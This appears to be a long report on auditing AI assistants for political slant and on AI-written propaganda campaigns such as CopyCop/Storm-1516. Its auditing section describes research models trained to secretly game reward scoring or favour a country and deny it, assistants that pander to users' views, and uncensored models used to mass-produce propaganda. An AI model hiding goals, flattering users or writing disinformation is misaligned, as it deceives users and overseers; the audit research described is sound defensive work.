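An auditor of an open-weight model can often download the base model it was built from. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 with three models that others had fine-tuned from it. Lapa is meant for Ukrainian speakers, Saiga for Russian speakers, and MamayLM, made by a Bulgarian institute, for Ukraine. The researchers asked each model to divide 100% between the well-supported position and the Kremlin's on ten disputes, such as whether the Euromaidan protests of 2013–14 were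 an American coup.

| Model | Intended users | Average probability for the well-supported position, asked in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian speakers | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainians | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 (base) | General | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian speakers | 50.5% |

An auditor who judged Lapa and Saiga by their makers' aims would have accused the wrong model of slant. On the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the well-supported position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. The two models listed much the same facts, but Saiga called the Kremlin's arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as respectable counterarguments. Kamińska and Klynina suspect that Lapa's training included little political writing and that Saiga's included some of the many Russian-language texts that refute these claims, but they did not examine either model's training data. MamayLM's score suggests that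 a model's national purpose predicts very little about its slant.

The study is small, and its numbers depend heavily on the prompt format. These figures come from a long analytical prompt, in response to which Gemma listed more arguments for a distinct Ukrainian nation than against it and rated them stronger, but gave that position 35%. With a short conversational prompt, the figure was 75%. An auditor should therefore write each question in several ways and be wary of any result that appears in only one version.

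### How many questions it takes

Assistants generate their words partly at random, so the auditor has to repeat each question in a fresh conversation. Kamińska and Klynina switched the randomness off and got identical figures in all five runs. Doing this is useful for comparing models, but users of commercial assistants rarely have the option.

Suppose an assistant makes a false claim about one party in 5% of answers and about the other in 10%. The number of questions needed for each party is about

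*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p_1*(1 − *p_1*) + *p_2*(1 − *p_2*)] / (*p_1* − *p_2*)²,

where *p_1* and *p_2* are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the bracket comes to 0.1375 and the last term to 0.0025, so *n* is about 430. Telling 5% from 6% would take more than 8,000 questions per party. A subtle slant is therefore expensive to prove even when the auditor knows exactly where to look.

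The formula assumes that every answer is independent, and answers to the same question are not. If an auditor asks 43 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 430 answers are worth only

430 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 78

independent ones. More questions are usually a better use of money than more repeats. *Model Audit*, an online update of Waight and colleagues' work on state media, reports that its margins of error grow by about 30% when it allows for this kind of overlap. An audit with the same overlap would need 1.3², or 1.69, times as many questions, which raises 430 to about 730.

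Many published audits are far smaller. The Kyiv Independent reported a test in which Yandex's Alice endorsed Kremlin claims in 86% of its Russian answers. The test covered seven facts, so 86% presumably means six of the seven, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. Any rate in that range would be alarming, but the test is too small to rank Alice against an assistant that scored 70%.

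### Why ordinary benchmarks miss triggers

A slant on a trigger is a different problem, because the auditor may never ask the question that sets it off. If the slant shows on one question in 1,000, the chance that *n* random questions all miss it is

(1 − 0.001)^*n*.

For 1,000 questions this is 37%, and for 3,000 it is 5%. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the slant appears every time the trigger does and the grader always notices it. If only half of the triggered answers are visibly slanted, the auditor needs about 6,000 questions to reduce the risk to 5%.

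An ordinary benchmark is worse than a random sample at detecting slant. Its questions are fixed and cover general subjects, so if the trigger is a candidate for mayor whom no question mentions, the benchmark will miss the slant however often the auditor runs it. If one question in 1,350 includes the trigger, a complete failure on it lowers the average score by only 0.07 percentage points, which looks like noise. PoisonGPT's makers relied on this when they showed that their edited model still did well on a standard test.

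Targeted questions are much more efficient. The auditor lists the names and topics that someone might have paid to influence, and puts each into the same set of texts, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed. But a long list produces false alarms. If the auditor tests 40 names separately and allows a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about two will look suspicious even if the assistant has no slant. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by 40 and accept only results that would arise by chance less than 0.125% of the time. Retesting the suspicious names on new questions is just as good, and easier to explain to a court or a newspaper.

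### Grading blind

Graders, whether people or models, should not know which assistant wrote the answers or which result the auditor expects. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated 4,800 statements on 24 topics. The models largely agreed with one another when they had no information about the author. When the researchers attributed the same statements to Chinese authors, all four models rated them lower.

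Large audits need models as graders because, as Greene and Shapiro point out, people cannot grade answers by hand on that scale. But a grader may have a slant of its own or favour models related to it. *Model Audit* reduces this risk with a panel of six models from five developers, one of them Chinese. Each grader sees two answers in random order, so a preference for whichever comes first cannot bias the result.

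Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader, then checked it against others. Sonnet agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed in 92% of cases, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. This suggests the grading is consistent, but it is weaker evidence that the grading is fair, because models that learned from much the same web text could agree and still share a slant. Having people from both parties grade a small sample would be a better check.

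Graders can also apply the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked.

Auditors should decide how to treat refusals before the audit begins. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in at least one language and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. Leaving refusals out makes the comparison cleaner, but it hides the slant of an assistant that refuses to criticise one side but not the other. Counting them as neutral hides this slant too, as Timoneda's work on Grok showed. It is safest to report refusals separately for each side.

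Grading tone alone is not enough, either. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* summarises a 2026 study of nine models' answers to 145 sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the questions, and the Western ones at most 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they disputed the question's premise, left out key information or invented facts. Scoring only how favourably the answers described the government would have missed most of this.

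After grading the answers, the auditor can often test the difference with simple arithmetic. In the Latvian study, the Russian answers used hostile sources more often than the Latvian ones on 52 of the 54 questions. If language made no difference, each question would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the chance of at least 52 heads in 54 tosses is less than one in a trillion. The test counts each question once, so repeated answers cannot inflate the result.

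### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic released its test while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", so both companies had reasons to want a good result.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each written in five ways, from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

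- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, and angry liberal questions produced more than angry conservative ones.

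Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. The company released the requests and the grader's instructions. The main score is the share of pairs in which the model helped both sides equally well.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
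| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison was not quite equal. The Claude models ran with a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably affect the score. The comparison also covered mostly American politics and used only single questions rather than conversations.

Grok's 96% shows how much a test like this can miss. A few months earlier, the New York Times had found that xAI's instructions had moved more than half of Grok's political answers to the right. The prompt may have changed in between, but the two results could also both be correct, because a model can write an equally good essay for either party and still give a slanted answer when someone asks which side commits more political violence. Musk had promised to change how Grok answers that question, and a test built on paired essays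 does little to measure it.

OpenAI also applied its grader to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI's test with written questions left out web search. An outside auditor should start with web search, because choosing the sources is one of the easiest ways for an operator to slant an assistant.

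### What counts as neutral

Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that developers can only approximate neutrality, in different ways for different purposes. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) measured public perception by asking more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Public perception is a sensible standard for a product that everyone uses, but a true answer that most people dislike would score badly.

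Defining neutrality as equal treatment works reasonably well for disputes about values, such as how high taxes should be, but on a question of fact equal treatment can itself be a slant. Lapa divided its probability almost evenly between the historical record and the Kremlin's version, so an auditor using that definition would have called it the fairest of the four models.

In June 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language published a benchmark that rewards models for rejecting Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the institute put 75 questions about 14 Kremlin narratives to 60 models, in neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. Each answer scored from 1 point, for repeating the narrative, to 5. The questions were in Estonian, English and Russian, and experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, helped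 choose the narratives and checked the grader.

Anthropic's models took the top places, led by Claude Fable 5 with 95.2, but the grader was also an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5. The experts' check makes a large bias towards Anthropic's models unlikely, though adding a second grader from another company would have been a simple precaution. Desmarais (2026) reports that all four models from the French company Mistral did badly, and Trabucchi, in *European AI and the propaganda test*, puts Mistral 47th out of 60.

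BNN's *Pētījums* (2026) reports that loaded questions nearly doubled the rate of propaganda-style answers in some cases. The best models answered much the same in all three languages, while the weaker ones varied by up to 15%. Cheap and open-weight models were clearly worse in Russian, and one of the institute's researchers said many public institutions have to use these models.

The benchmark measures models' resistance but doesn't measure their developers' intent. Nobody suspects Mistral, for example, of wanting to help the Kremlin. The models also had no web search, so the ranking may not hold for the assistants people use. Trabucchi points out that the Estonian government funds the Institute of the Estonian Language. That gives the institute a stake in the subject as well as unusual expertise. Its *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* publishes the scores and methods for others to check.

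Before testing an assistant, an auditor can sort the questions into disputes about values and disputes about facts, and cite a published source for each fact. This avoids much of the argument over the audit, because critics can object to particular entries instead of rejecting the whole audit.

### Looking for the cause

A confirmed difference may still not be deliberate, because assistants commonly adjust their answers to the user's apparent politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested this with language models playing users of various political outlooks, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and recommended different news sources to different users. A conservative auditor and a liberal one could therefore each conclude that the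 assistant favoured their own side, or the other side if they had posed as opponents. Auditors can control for this by using new accounts with memory off, then repeating the audit with equal numbers of scripted users from each side.

The auditor's own tools can also create differences between models' answers. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* explains why its researchers had to redo an audit of how six models answer questions about Iran in Persian. They had reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many providers, and left web search on its default setting. OpenRouter used the model developer's own search for some models, but silently used Exa, an American search index, for DeepSeek and Mistral. A difference between DeepSeek's and ChatGPT's answers might therefore have come from the search engine.

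The best way to find a cause is to change one part at a time and see whether the slant goes away.

| What the auditor changes | Where the slant probably came from, if it disappears |
|---|---|
| Turns web search off | The pages the assistant finds, or the operator's choice of sources |
| Uses the developer version, without the product's system prompt | The system prompt or a filter |
| Uses a new account with memory off | Personalisation |
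| Runs the base model instead | Fine-tuning |

These conclusions are only probable. Turning search off may also make a model refuse more often, as Grok did in Convovo's election test, and a refusal can hide a preference that is still there. If the slant remains after every change an outsider can make, it is probably in the weights or in instructions that the company adds to every version.

### Looking inside the model

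An auditor who has the weights of both a suspect model and its base model can subtract one set from the other. This can expose an edit to a single fact, but ordinary fine-tuning leaves millions of small differences with no obvious meaning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the models' internal activity instead. They gave both models the same random text, recorded the activity at the first few words and subtracted one recording from the other. The average difference represents what fine-tuning added. When they amplified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote, the model produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data, even though nobody had mentioned the subject. The method worked on models that others had trained to treat false facts as true, and on models of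 up to 32 billion weights. An AI agent given these traces identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more often than one that could only ask the model questions.

This is close to what an auditor wants, because it doesn't require guessing the trigger. But in the experiments, models were fine-tuned on one narrow subject, and the trace was much weaker when the training data also contained ordinary text, as a commercial developer's would.

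Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested auditors as well as methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to secretly seek high scores from the automated scoring systems used in training, even where those systems were known to be wrong. The model did not disclose this aim when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found it. They searched the data, prompted the model to behave in revealing ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and did not find the aim.

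Outsiders who audit a commercial assistant are in the fourth team's position. That team's failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible, and later work is more encouraging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it denies when asked. These behaviours include hidden loyalty, in which the model secretly favours a particular country's interests, and opposition to AI regulation.

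The researchers had an AI agent investigate these models with different sets of tools. Tools for reading a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's answers, particularly those in which another model wrote a wide variety of questions. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. Behaviours learned from documents about the model were easier to find than those learned from example conversations.

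The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Three teams in the 2025 experiment had the training data. This is probably the most useful evidence, because slanted examples are much easier to recognise in a file than in a model's behaviour. A regulator that can demand only one thing from a company should consider asking for the training data rather than the weights.

### What answers can prove about intent

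An assistant's answers can show that a slant exists, how large it is, whom it favours and roughly when it began, but not who is responsible. Lapa's answers would look like sabotage to anyone who did not know how Lapa was made, and Graham and colleagues produced a broad political slant with 50 harmless answers about personnel management.

A slant is more likely to be deliberate if it affects one politician but none of that politician's allies, if it changes suddenly without a new model release, or if the assistant deletes a correct answer halfway through. The general lean of web text doesn't easily explain these patterns. A benefit to the assistant's owner is weak evidence of intent, as Grok's searches for Musk's posts showed.

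Even a striking pattern may be more likely to be accidental than deliberate, because accidental slant is so common. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 slants of a certain size is deliberate, and that the pattern an auditor finds is ten times as likely when the slant is deliberate as when it is accidental. The pattern then raises the odds of intent from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%, which would be enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation.

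The auditor should therefore publish what the answers support, for example that an assistant began describing one party more harshly between two dates while rival assistants did not. Before publishing, the auditor should send the company the finding and ask for the system prompts and the record of changes from that period. A company with an innocent explanation can usually document it. When Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in May 2025, users noticed at once, but they could not be sure that someone had changed its prompt until xAI confirmed it.

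## How cheaply a campaign can produce content, and how it is traced

Some campaigns use a language model to write articles and posts for their own sites and social media accounts, rather than trying to influence other people's assistants. If the campaign runs the model itself, outsiders cannot prompt it as they can an assistant, so investigators have only the published text and whatever they can learn about the servers, money and people behind it.

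The main case is Storm-1516, a Russian operation that Microsoft named, and CopyCop, the network of fake news sites that carries many of its stories. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) uses both names for the same operation. Viginum, part of the French security secretariat SGDSN, counts CopyCop as one of several channels that Storm-1516 uses.

### Who runs CopyCop

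John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who moved to Russia in 2016, very probably operates the sites. According to Recorded Future, he has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

Belton (2024), in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*, reported that documents obtained by a European intelligence service show a GRU officer funding Dougan. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center. According to GZERO Media's *Questions remain after sanctions on a Russian disinformation network*, the Treasury's reasons were that the Center had built its own server for AI tools, to avoid detection by foreign hosting companies, and maintained about 100 fake news sites. A year later the European Union sanctioned Dougan. In the same month Russia gave him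 a medal for his "fight in the information war", according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*.

In November 2026 hackers published messages and files from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that an associate regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for the fake sites in 2022 and 2023. Earlier press reports place this associate in GRU Unit 29155. The leaked data are incomplete and came from an anonymous source. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that the German newsroom CORRECTIV checked samples against other data, and that one person confirmed sending Dougan an email found in the leak.

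The hacked files agree with the papers from 2024, which reached journalists by a different route, so wholesale forgery is unlikely. But the payments Hock describes predate Meta's release of Llama 3, the model family CopyCop probably uses now, so they cannot show who paid for the AI server. According to Recorded Future, the Treasury and Belton's newspaper, The Washington Post, have both said that the GRU paid for it. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports the same claim from Ukrainian intelligence, a party to the war.

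Attributions still differ in detail. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) treats the operation as still active and notes that Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the older Russian troll farm. Both accounts may be right, since Viginum found people from that agency's circle and from the Center's.

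### Three hundred sites, few of them in use

Recorded Future counted at least 200 new CopyCop sites in 2025, on top of 94 aimed at Germany's election that February. Most pose as local news outlets in France or the United States. Others imitate political parties, and one group poses as a fact-checking organisation that publishes in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, among other languages.

A few of the sites carry fabricated stories, such as a forged document or an interview with an invented whistle-blower. The rest of the content is ordinary news that a model has rewritten with a pro-Russian tilt, which makes a site look real to someone who follows a link to it. Of 35 American sites that the campaign registered on one day in January 2025, only six had carried its fabrications or been mentioned on social media by the time of the report. The other 29 were republishing news and were apparently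 being held in reserve.

### From OpenAI's model to its own

CopyCop used an outside model before it ran its own. In September 2023, an article on DC Weekly, one of the campaign's early sites, carried a note naming OpenAI's GPT-3 as its source. By late 2024 the campaign had its own server, and Recorded Future thinks it now uses an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, altered so that it rarely refuses a request.

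The move to self-hosted models made campaigns much harder to investigate. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was able to find and disrupt Russian and Iranian campaigns on ChatGPT. When a campaign hosts its own model, nobody outside the campaign has a record of its requests. Investigators see an instruction only if the model accidentally repeats it in an article and nobody removes it before publication.

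Campaigns often publish articles with the model's messages to its operator left in, which helps investigators. One article on a fake Louisiana site began with a statement from the model that it could not visit external websites and would rely on information up to January 2023. Another contained a request for clearer instructions. A simple explanation is that nobody reads the articles before they go online. Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals also makes it worse at following instructions. That may be true, but it would not explain why DC Weekly made the same kind of mistake with OpenAI's model.

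### Trained on state media, or only instructed?

Recorded Future's publications conflict on how the model acquired its slant. *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, a summary for general readers, describes the models as "fine-tuned on Russian state media sources". According to the full report, Dougan said at a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on, but the report does not show that TASS supplied them or that he trained anything. At the same meeting, he complained that no very good models existed for amplifying Russian news.

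The slant in the published articles seems to come from instructions given to the model rather than from its training. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, found one article that opens with a ten-point checklist, written by the model, of its compliance with its instructions. The model had been told to rewrite an article in French, remove references to other media, condemn President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, and write positively about Vladimir Putin, which a model trained to favour Russia would probably not need to be told.

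The article is about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's circle, but near the end it praises Putin's "clear-sighted" vision, which has no connection to the subject. Before that, it repeatedly warns against conspiracy theories and against blaming Jews as a group. This looks like the work of a general-purpose model going through a list. Notes on DC Weekly show the same method. One explains that an article favoured Trump and the Republicans "in accordance with the provided context".

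CopyCop may also have fine-tuned its model, since a fine-tuned model can be given instructions too, but instructions alone would be enough to produce what it publishes. A campaign that relies on instructions needs no training data and little skill, and it can change its political line by editing a sentence. If police seized its server, they might find a model identical to a public download, with no trace of the campaign in its weights.

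### What the French articles have in common

Icard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the campaign's sites, covering the year to December 2025. Sites were disappearing as investigators exposed them, so the collection includes only articles that were still online. For comparison, they took 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 sources at the press group SIPA Ouest-France.

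They scored both sets with VAGO, a program that looks for vague words, opinionated words and concrete details. Its objectivity score is

*O* / (*O* + *S*),

where *O* counts markers of fact, such as names, dates and amounts, and *S* counts markers of opinion. They also measured how many sentences contained a quotation and how much text the articles shared.

| Measure | French press | CopyCop |
|---|---|---|
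| Share of sentences with a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Articles that share over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | about 10% |

CopyCop's articles were also vaguer and more negative, and on one measure they grew more negative towards the end. An article about thefts of expensive bicycles accused Macron's government of worsening an economic crisis by ignoring the thefts. Their objectivity score was lower than the press's on 19 of 20 topics, so the choice of subjects does not explain the gap.

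The differences fit the checklist, since an order to leave out other media would reduce quotations and an order to condemn people would add opinion. But only one article contains the full checklist, and the two collections differ in more than who or what wrote them, because one is propaganda and the other is journalism. Earlier work on propaganda sites that Viginum identified in 2023 found that only 35% of their articles had adequate sources, compared with 80% in the mainstream press. Thin sourcing may therefore be a sign of propaganda in general. It can help a platform decide which sites to examine, but it does not prove that a model wrote the text.

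The leftover instructions are much better proof. The researchers had another language model search every article for them, and it found traces on 50 of the 84 sites:

- 115 articles in which the model commented on its task
- 81 in which it claimed an identity, such as an expert with 30 years' experience, most of them on one site
- 42 with stray English

Together these make up 9% of the collection. The figure is approximate, because nobody checked the searching model's work against human judgement. The stray English is the weakest evidence, because at least one example, an invitation to receive new posts by email, could easily come from the website's own software. Without that group, the share is about 7%. The 34 sites with no traces may be just as automated, since a model that follows its instructions leaves none.

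### Which model wrote them

Icard and colleagues also tested whether the articles came from Llama 3. Their method, RAIDAR, relies on the observation that a language model asked to improve a text usually changes it less if a model wrote it than if a person did. The similarity between a text and its rewrite is

1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

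If an article of 1,000 characters needs 300 edits to become a rewrite of the same length, the score is 0.7. The researchers had each of seven models rewrite both collections using seven different requests. Three of the models were the versions of Llama 3 that Recorded Future had named, and nobody had suspected the other four.

All three Llama versions changed CopyCop's articles less than the press articles, as predicted. Mistral and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral, did too, and Mistral showed the widest gap. Qwen showed no clear difference, and Gemma changed CopyCop's articles more. The campaign may have used both Llama and Mistral models, or the test may be unable to tell the two families apart.

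The effect is also small, with an article's collection accounting for only about 2% of the variation between articles' average scores. Such a difference is easy to detect across thousands of articles but is almost no help in judging a single one, so a newspaper could not responsibly use this test to name the model behind one suspicious article.

The test can also go wrong if researchers leave the real model out of the candidates, because a similar one may be wrongly identified as the source. Short, formulaic articles with few quotations may also need less rewriting, whoever wrote them. The results for Qwen and Gemma show that this cannot be true for every model, but it could still affect the results for Llama and Mistral. French articles known to come from each candidate would be a better comparison than newspaper articles written by people.

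Recorded Future arrived at Llama from different evidence, which has its own weaknesses. Dougan had mentioned an uncensored Llama model at the Moscow meeting. The January 2023 date in the Louisiana article was also close to March 2023, which Recorded Future gives as the end of Llama's training data, though models are often wrong about such dates. Recorded Future then picked the two most popular uncensored versions. Together with the rewriting test, this evidence makes the Llama 3 family probable, but the exact version is little more than an informed guess.

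Even a certain answer would not identify the campaign or let Meta stop it, because anyone can download Llama.

### Following the servers

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda Factories*, advises investigators to concentrate on infrastructure because a campaign can swap its model in an afternoon but takes longer to replace its servers and the software that schedules its posts.

Recorded Future's case against Dougan rests largely on such traces. The 35 American sites almost certainly shared one server address, although most used a service that hides it. The German edition of the fake fact-checker was at an address in Russia that almost certainly also hosted Dougan's personal projects. One of those projects had a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with models on one's own machine. Dougan himself supplied missing evidence when he let French television film his screen, which showed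 code that starts Ollama, a program for running downloaded models.

Websites that share an IP address may have different owners, because hosting companies put unrelated customers on the same server. A NATO framework for attributing Russian operations therefore combines technical evidence with evidence about behaviour and context. The contextual evidence in CopyCop's case includes payments and private messages, and is far stronger than usual because someone hacked the main suspect. For most campaigns, investigators can only say that an attribution is "very likely".

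### What AI changed at DC Weekly

Researchers can compare DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced their names with its own. After that date, it mostly had OpenAI's model rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media.

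Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers took that earlier level from the busier part of the period before the change, because including the two slow months just before it would have made the rise look larger. They could not rule out that the campaign also gained staff or money at about the same time.

They report that the site's range of topics widened too. Their measure is entropy,

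*H* = −Σ *p_i* log *p_i*,

where *p_i* is the share of an article that a program assigns to topic *i*, out of 28. An article on one topic scores zero, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly, this means that individual articles mixed more topics, which is not quite the same as the site covering more of them. The change in its sources is clearer evidence of a wider range.

Copying an article costs almost nothing, so AI cannot have saved the campaign much per article. The benefit was a wider choice of source articles. A site that copies has to find articles that already have the slant it wants, whereas a model can translate an article from anywhere and add the slant. The campaign also had the model score possible source articles for importance, which would otherwise be an editor's job. In a survey, 880 Americans found the site as credible as before it used AI, and its articles about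 as persuasive.

Rewriting made the site's articles harder to trace. Searching for a sentence from one no longer led to the original, so Wack and colleagues had to match articles by their facts, quotations and pictures. This worked for many articles because the site usually published its version on the same day as the original and with the same photograph.

### Small models in an argument

Language models can easily rewrite news, but a campaign on social media also has to answer people who disagree. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik tested whether small models running on a powerful laptop can do this. Four models, one of them built into Google's Chrome browser, played eight invented characters with different politics and manners. They replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each character answered the opening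 post and, separately, the comment that had persuaded the original poster.

None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. If the replies were independent, the true refusal rate is probably below 3/11,520, or 0.026%. The replies matched their characters well, with typical scores of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and the choice of model made little difference. The extreme characters became more extreme when they faced a counterargument. Depending on the model, 69% to 85% of their replies to one counted as strongly ideological, compared with 42% to 64% of their direct replies.

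One of the four models tested gave these scores, and no person graded the replies or posted them. The experiment therefore shows that small models will write as partisans on request, but it doesn't show that the replies would fool anyone. At most a quarter of any model's direct replies came within 20% of the requested length.

Olejnik suggests that platforms could look for accounts whose views and manner stay unnaturally consistent across conversations. The idea is plausible but untested, because the experiment included no human accounts for comparison. Committed partisans can be consistent too, so a platform that relied on this sign alone would probably suspend some of them.

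### What a thousand articles cost

The rewriting test by Icard and colleagues also gives a basis for estimating CopyCop's costs, because rewriting French news is almost exactly what CopyCop's model does. Each of the seven models produced about 35,000 rewrites, which took between 53 and 149 hours on one data-centre graphics card. That is 1.5 to 4.2 hours per thousand articles. The cost of a thousand usable articles is then

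hours per thousand × price per hour / share of articles that are usable.

If a card rents for $2 an hour, a figure chosen for illustration, and every article is usable, a thousand articles cost between $3 and $8. At $10 an hour, with half the articles thrown away, the upper figure would be about $85. Larger models would cost more, as would articles longer than CopyCop's, which average about 250 tokens. At $2 an hour, the whole French collection would have cost at most about $22 to write.

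Checking the articles would cost more than writing them. At one minute each, a thousand articles would take a person almost 17 hours to check, or $83 at a wage of $5 an hour. In their 2023 forecast, Goldstein and colleagues assumed that someone would review machine-written posts, and treated the reviewer's time as the main expense. CopyCop seems to have avoided that expense by publishing articles without checking them for mistakes.

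Domain names are another cost. The French collection averages 31.5 articles per site, so a thousand articles would fill about 32 sites. If each domain costs $10 a year, also an assumed price, the total is about $320, roughly 40 to 100 times the cost of the text. The true ratio is probably lower, because the sites must have published some articles that the researchers could not collect. The campaign also has to register the sites without revealing who owns them, and it used at least 43 throwaway email addresses for the French ones.

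Finding an audience takes the most work. SGDSN's report describes 77 separate Storm-1516 operations up to March 2025, many of which needed a staged or faked video, sometimes with amateur actors. A throwaway or paid account posts the story first. Foreign news outlets, some of them probably paid, may then repeat it, and pro-Russian influencers spread it further. Public sources give no total for these payments, and *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that Dougan himself received virtually no money. Even so, a campaign that already pays only a few dollars per thousand articles would save little by using cheaper models.

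### Articles without readers

The studies of CopyCop count its sites and articles but not their visitors. Figures for the Pravda network suggest how small an audience can be relative to output. The network published about 20,000 articles every 48 hours across 150 sites, or roughly 2,000 per site each month. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, so if it published at the average rate, it had about one visitor for every two articles.

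CopyCop's known successes are individual fabrications. DC Weekly carried a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Meduza reports that JD Vance repeated another Storm-1516 story. Recorded Future says the campaign's stories routinely reach levels three and four, and have reached level five, on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which rates how far an influence operation spreads. The company sells monitoring of such campaigns, so it benefits if they seem important, but the yacht story's spread is well documented.

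An investigator who counts a campaign's articles is therefore measuring its filler, the content that is easiest to produce and least read. The number of fabricated stories and how far each one spread beyond the campaign's own accounts are better measures of the threat. The filler could still do harm without human readers if assistants retrieve it and, as with the Pravda sites, treat repeated claims as confirmed.

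## How far a slanted assistant changes what people think

An audit can show that an assistant's answers are slanted, but the harm depends on how far those answers change people's opinions. Most researchers have tested this by paying people to use a slanted model once and comparing their opinions before and after. They usually find a substantial effect. In November 2026, a much longer experiment, in which people used a covertly slanted assistant for eight weeks, found a very small effect. Both results can be right, because an assistant that argues its position only when the conversation naturally allows it will do so seldom and briefly.

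### Slant in a single session

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 with instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and did not tell them which. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, and discussed their plan with the chatbot before revising it. Democrats who had the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who had the liberal chatbot raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

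In the other task, participants used a chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, and most began by asking what the topic was. Their opinions mostly moved in the direction of the chatbot's slant. But on topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved people left about as much as the liberal one did, so a model can shift opinions without being told to.

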